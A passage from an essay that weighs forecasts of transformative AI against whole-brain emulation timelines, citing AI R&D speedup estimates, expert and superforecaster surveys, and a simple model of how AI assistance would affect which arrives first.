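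AI research itself comes closest. METR used internal Anthropic data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that most of the speedup is probably due to AI. A technology that is already speeding up its own development could become transformative quickly. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

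The threshold is arguably nearer than these tests suggest, because a technology counts as arriving once it is good and cheap enough to change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, AI could cross the threshold years before its effects appear in economic statistics.

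### Forecasts that disagree by decades

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects very rapid change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), starts from METR's estimate for Anthropic and attributes a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Most of the extrapolation methods they tried predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027.

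The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from one company. The group's record is also a reason for caution. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75 percent. The scenario was too fast, but much closer than any extrapolation from the AI of 2008.

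The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives much later dates. Part of the difference may be timing, since the panel answered months before METR's November reports. The panel's milestone can't explain the later dates, because the AI Futures Project's milestone of beating top experts at virtually all tasks is harder.

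*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a large survey of AI researchers. Their forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task is close to the panel's dates, but their forecast for full automation of labor is far later. The table lists all these dates beside the emulation dates.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
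| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it comes this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 2050, if it comes this century |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
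| Survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| Schons | First convincing human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | First human emulation at human speed | 2064 |

Full automation of labor is the only AI milestone forecast for well after the emulation dates. It requires far more than transformative AI does, because machines would have to take over all work. Researchers' forecasts for it also shifted by 48 years between two surveys a year apart.

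The panel's dates are a better challenge. Someone who accepts its 2050 for AI and Schons's late 2040s for emulation should expect emulation slightly before AI. But the panel's milestone, AI that beats strong professionals in every office job, is higher than Karnofsky's, AI that can do tasks worth half of all wages. Schons calls the emulation dates optimistic, and they assume that software does nearly all the proofreading of brain scans. If AI stalled until 2050, proofreading would probably stay expensive, so it makes little sense to combine the slowest AI forecast with the fastest emulation forecast.

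Starting from OpenAI's three-hour horizon, a more pessimistic assumption about AI than METR's 27 hours, a working year of about 2,000 hours is 9.4 doublings away. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would get there in late 2029. If each doubling took a year on real work, it would get there in early 2036. For AI to take until 2048, each doubling would have to last well over two years. The trend could stop, and an AI that finished year-long tasks half the time might still fall short of transformative, but AI would keep its lead over emulation even if the trend slowed a lot.

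### Why help from AI does not reverse the order

Emulation's proponents can hope that AI will speed up their work. AI already traces neurons, and a much better AI might also design the experiments. Whether emulation could then arrive first depends on how much more AI helps emulation research than it helps AI research.

Let $A$ and $E$ be the years of work left on transformative AI and on emulation at today's pace, and suppose that from now on AI speeds up the two kinds of research by factors $s_A$ and $s_E$. Emulation comes first only if $E/s_E < A/s_A$, which means

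$$\frac{s_E}{s_A} > \frac{E}{A}$$

If transformative AI is 7 years away and emulation is 21, emulation can arrive as early only if AI speeds up emulation research at least three times as much as it speeds up AI research. If AI research speeds up 1.7-fold, emulation research would need a speedup of more than fivefold. That seems unlikely, because AI researchers can test an idea by running a program, while brain researchers have to grow neurons for months.

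AI would help emulation most once it could do most of a neuroscientist's job, but such AI would already be transformative or close to it. If it arrived after $A$ years and then sped up the remaining work by a factor $s$, emulation that would otherwise have taken $E$ years would arrive after $A + (E - A)/s$ years. A large $s$ could shorten the wait to perhaps a year or so, but emulation would still come after the AI.

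Emulation could still arrive first if AI kept improving at work with checkable answers but never learned to choose a research direction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap of this kind. Tracing neurons and fitting cell models to recordings are both largely checkable, so such an AI could help emulation a great deal without being able to replace a scientist. Emulation might then arrive around the middle of the century or later. This is the most plausible way left for Hanson's order to hold, but it requires a long stall in the abilities that AI companies are spending the most to improve. An AI that could do every checkable task at low cost might also already be transformative by Karnofsky's definition.
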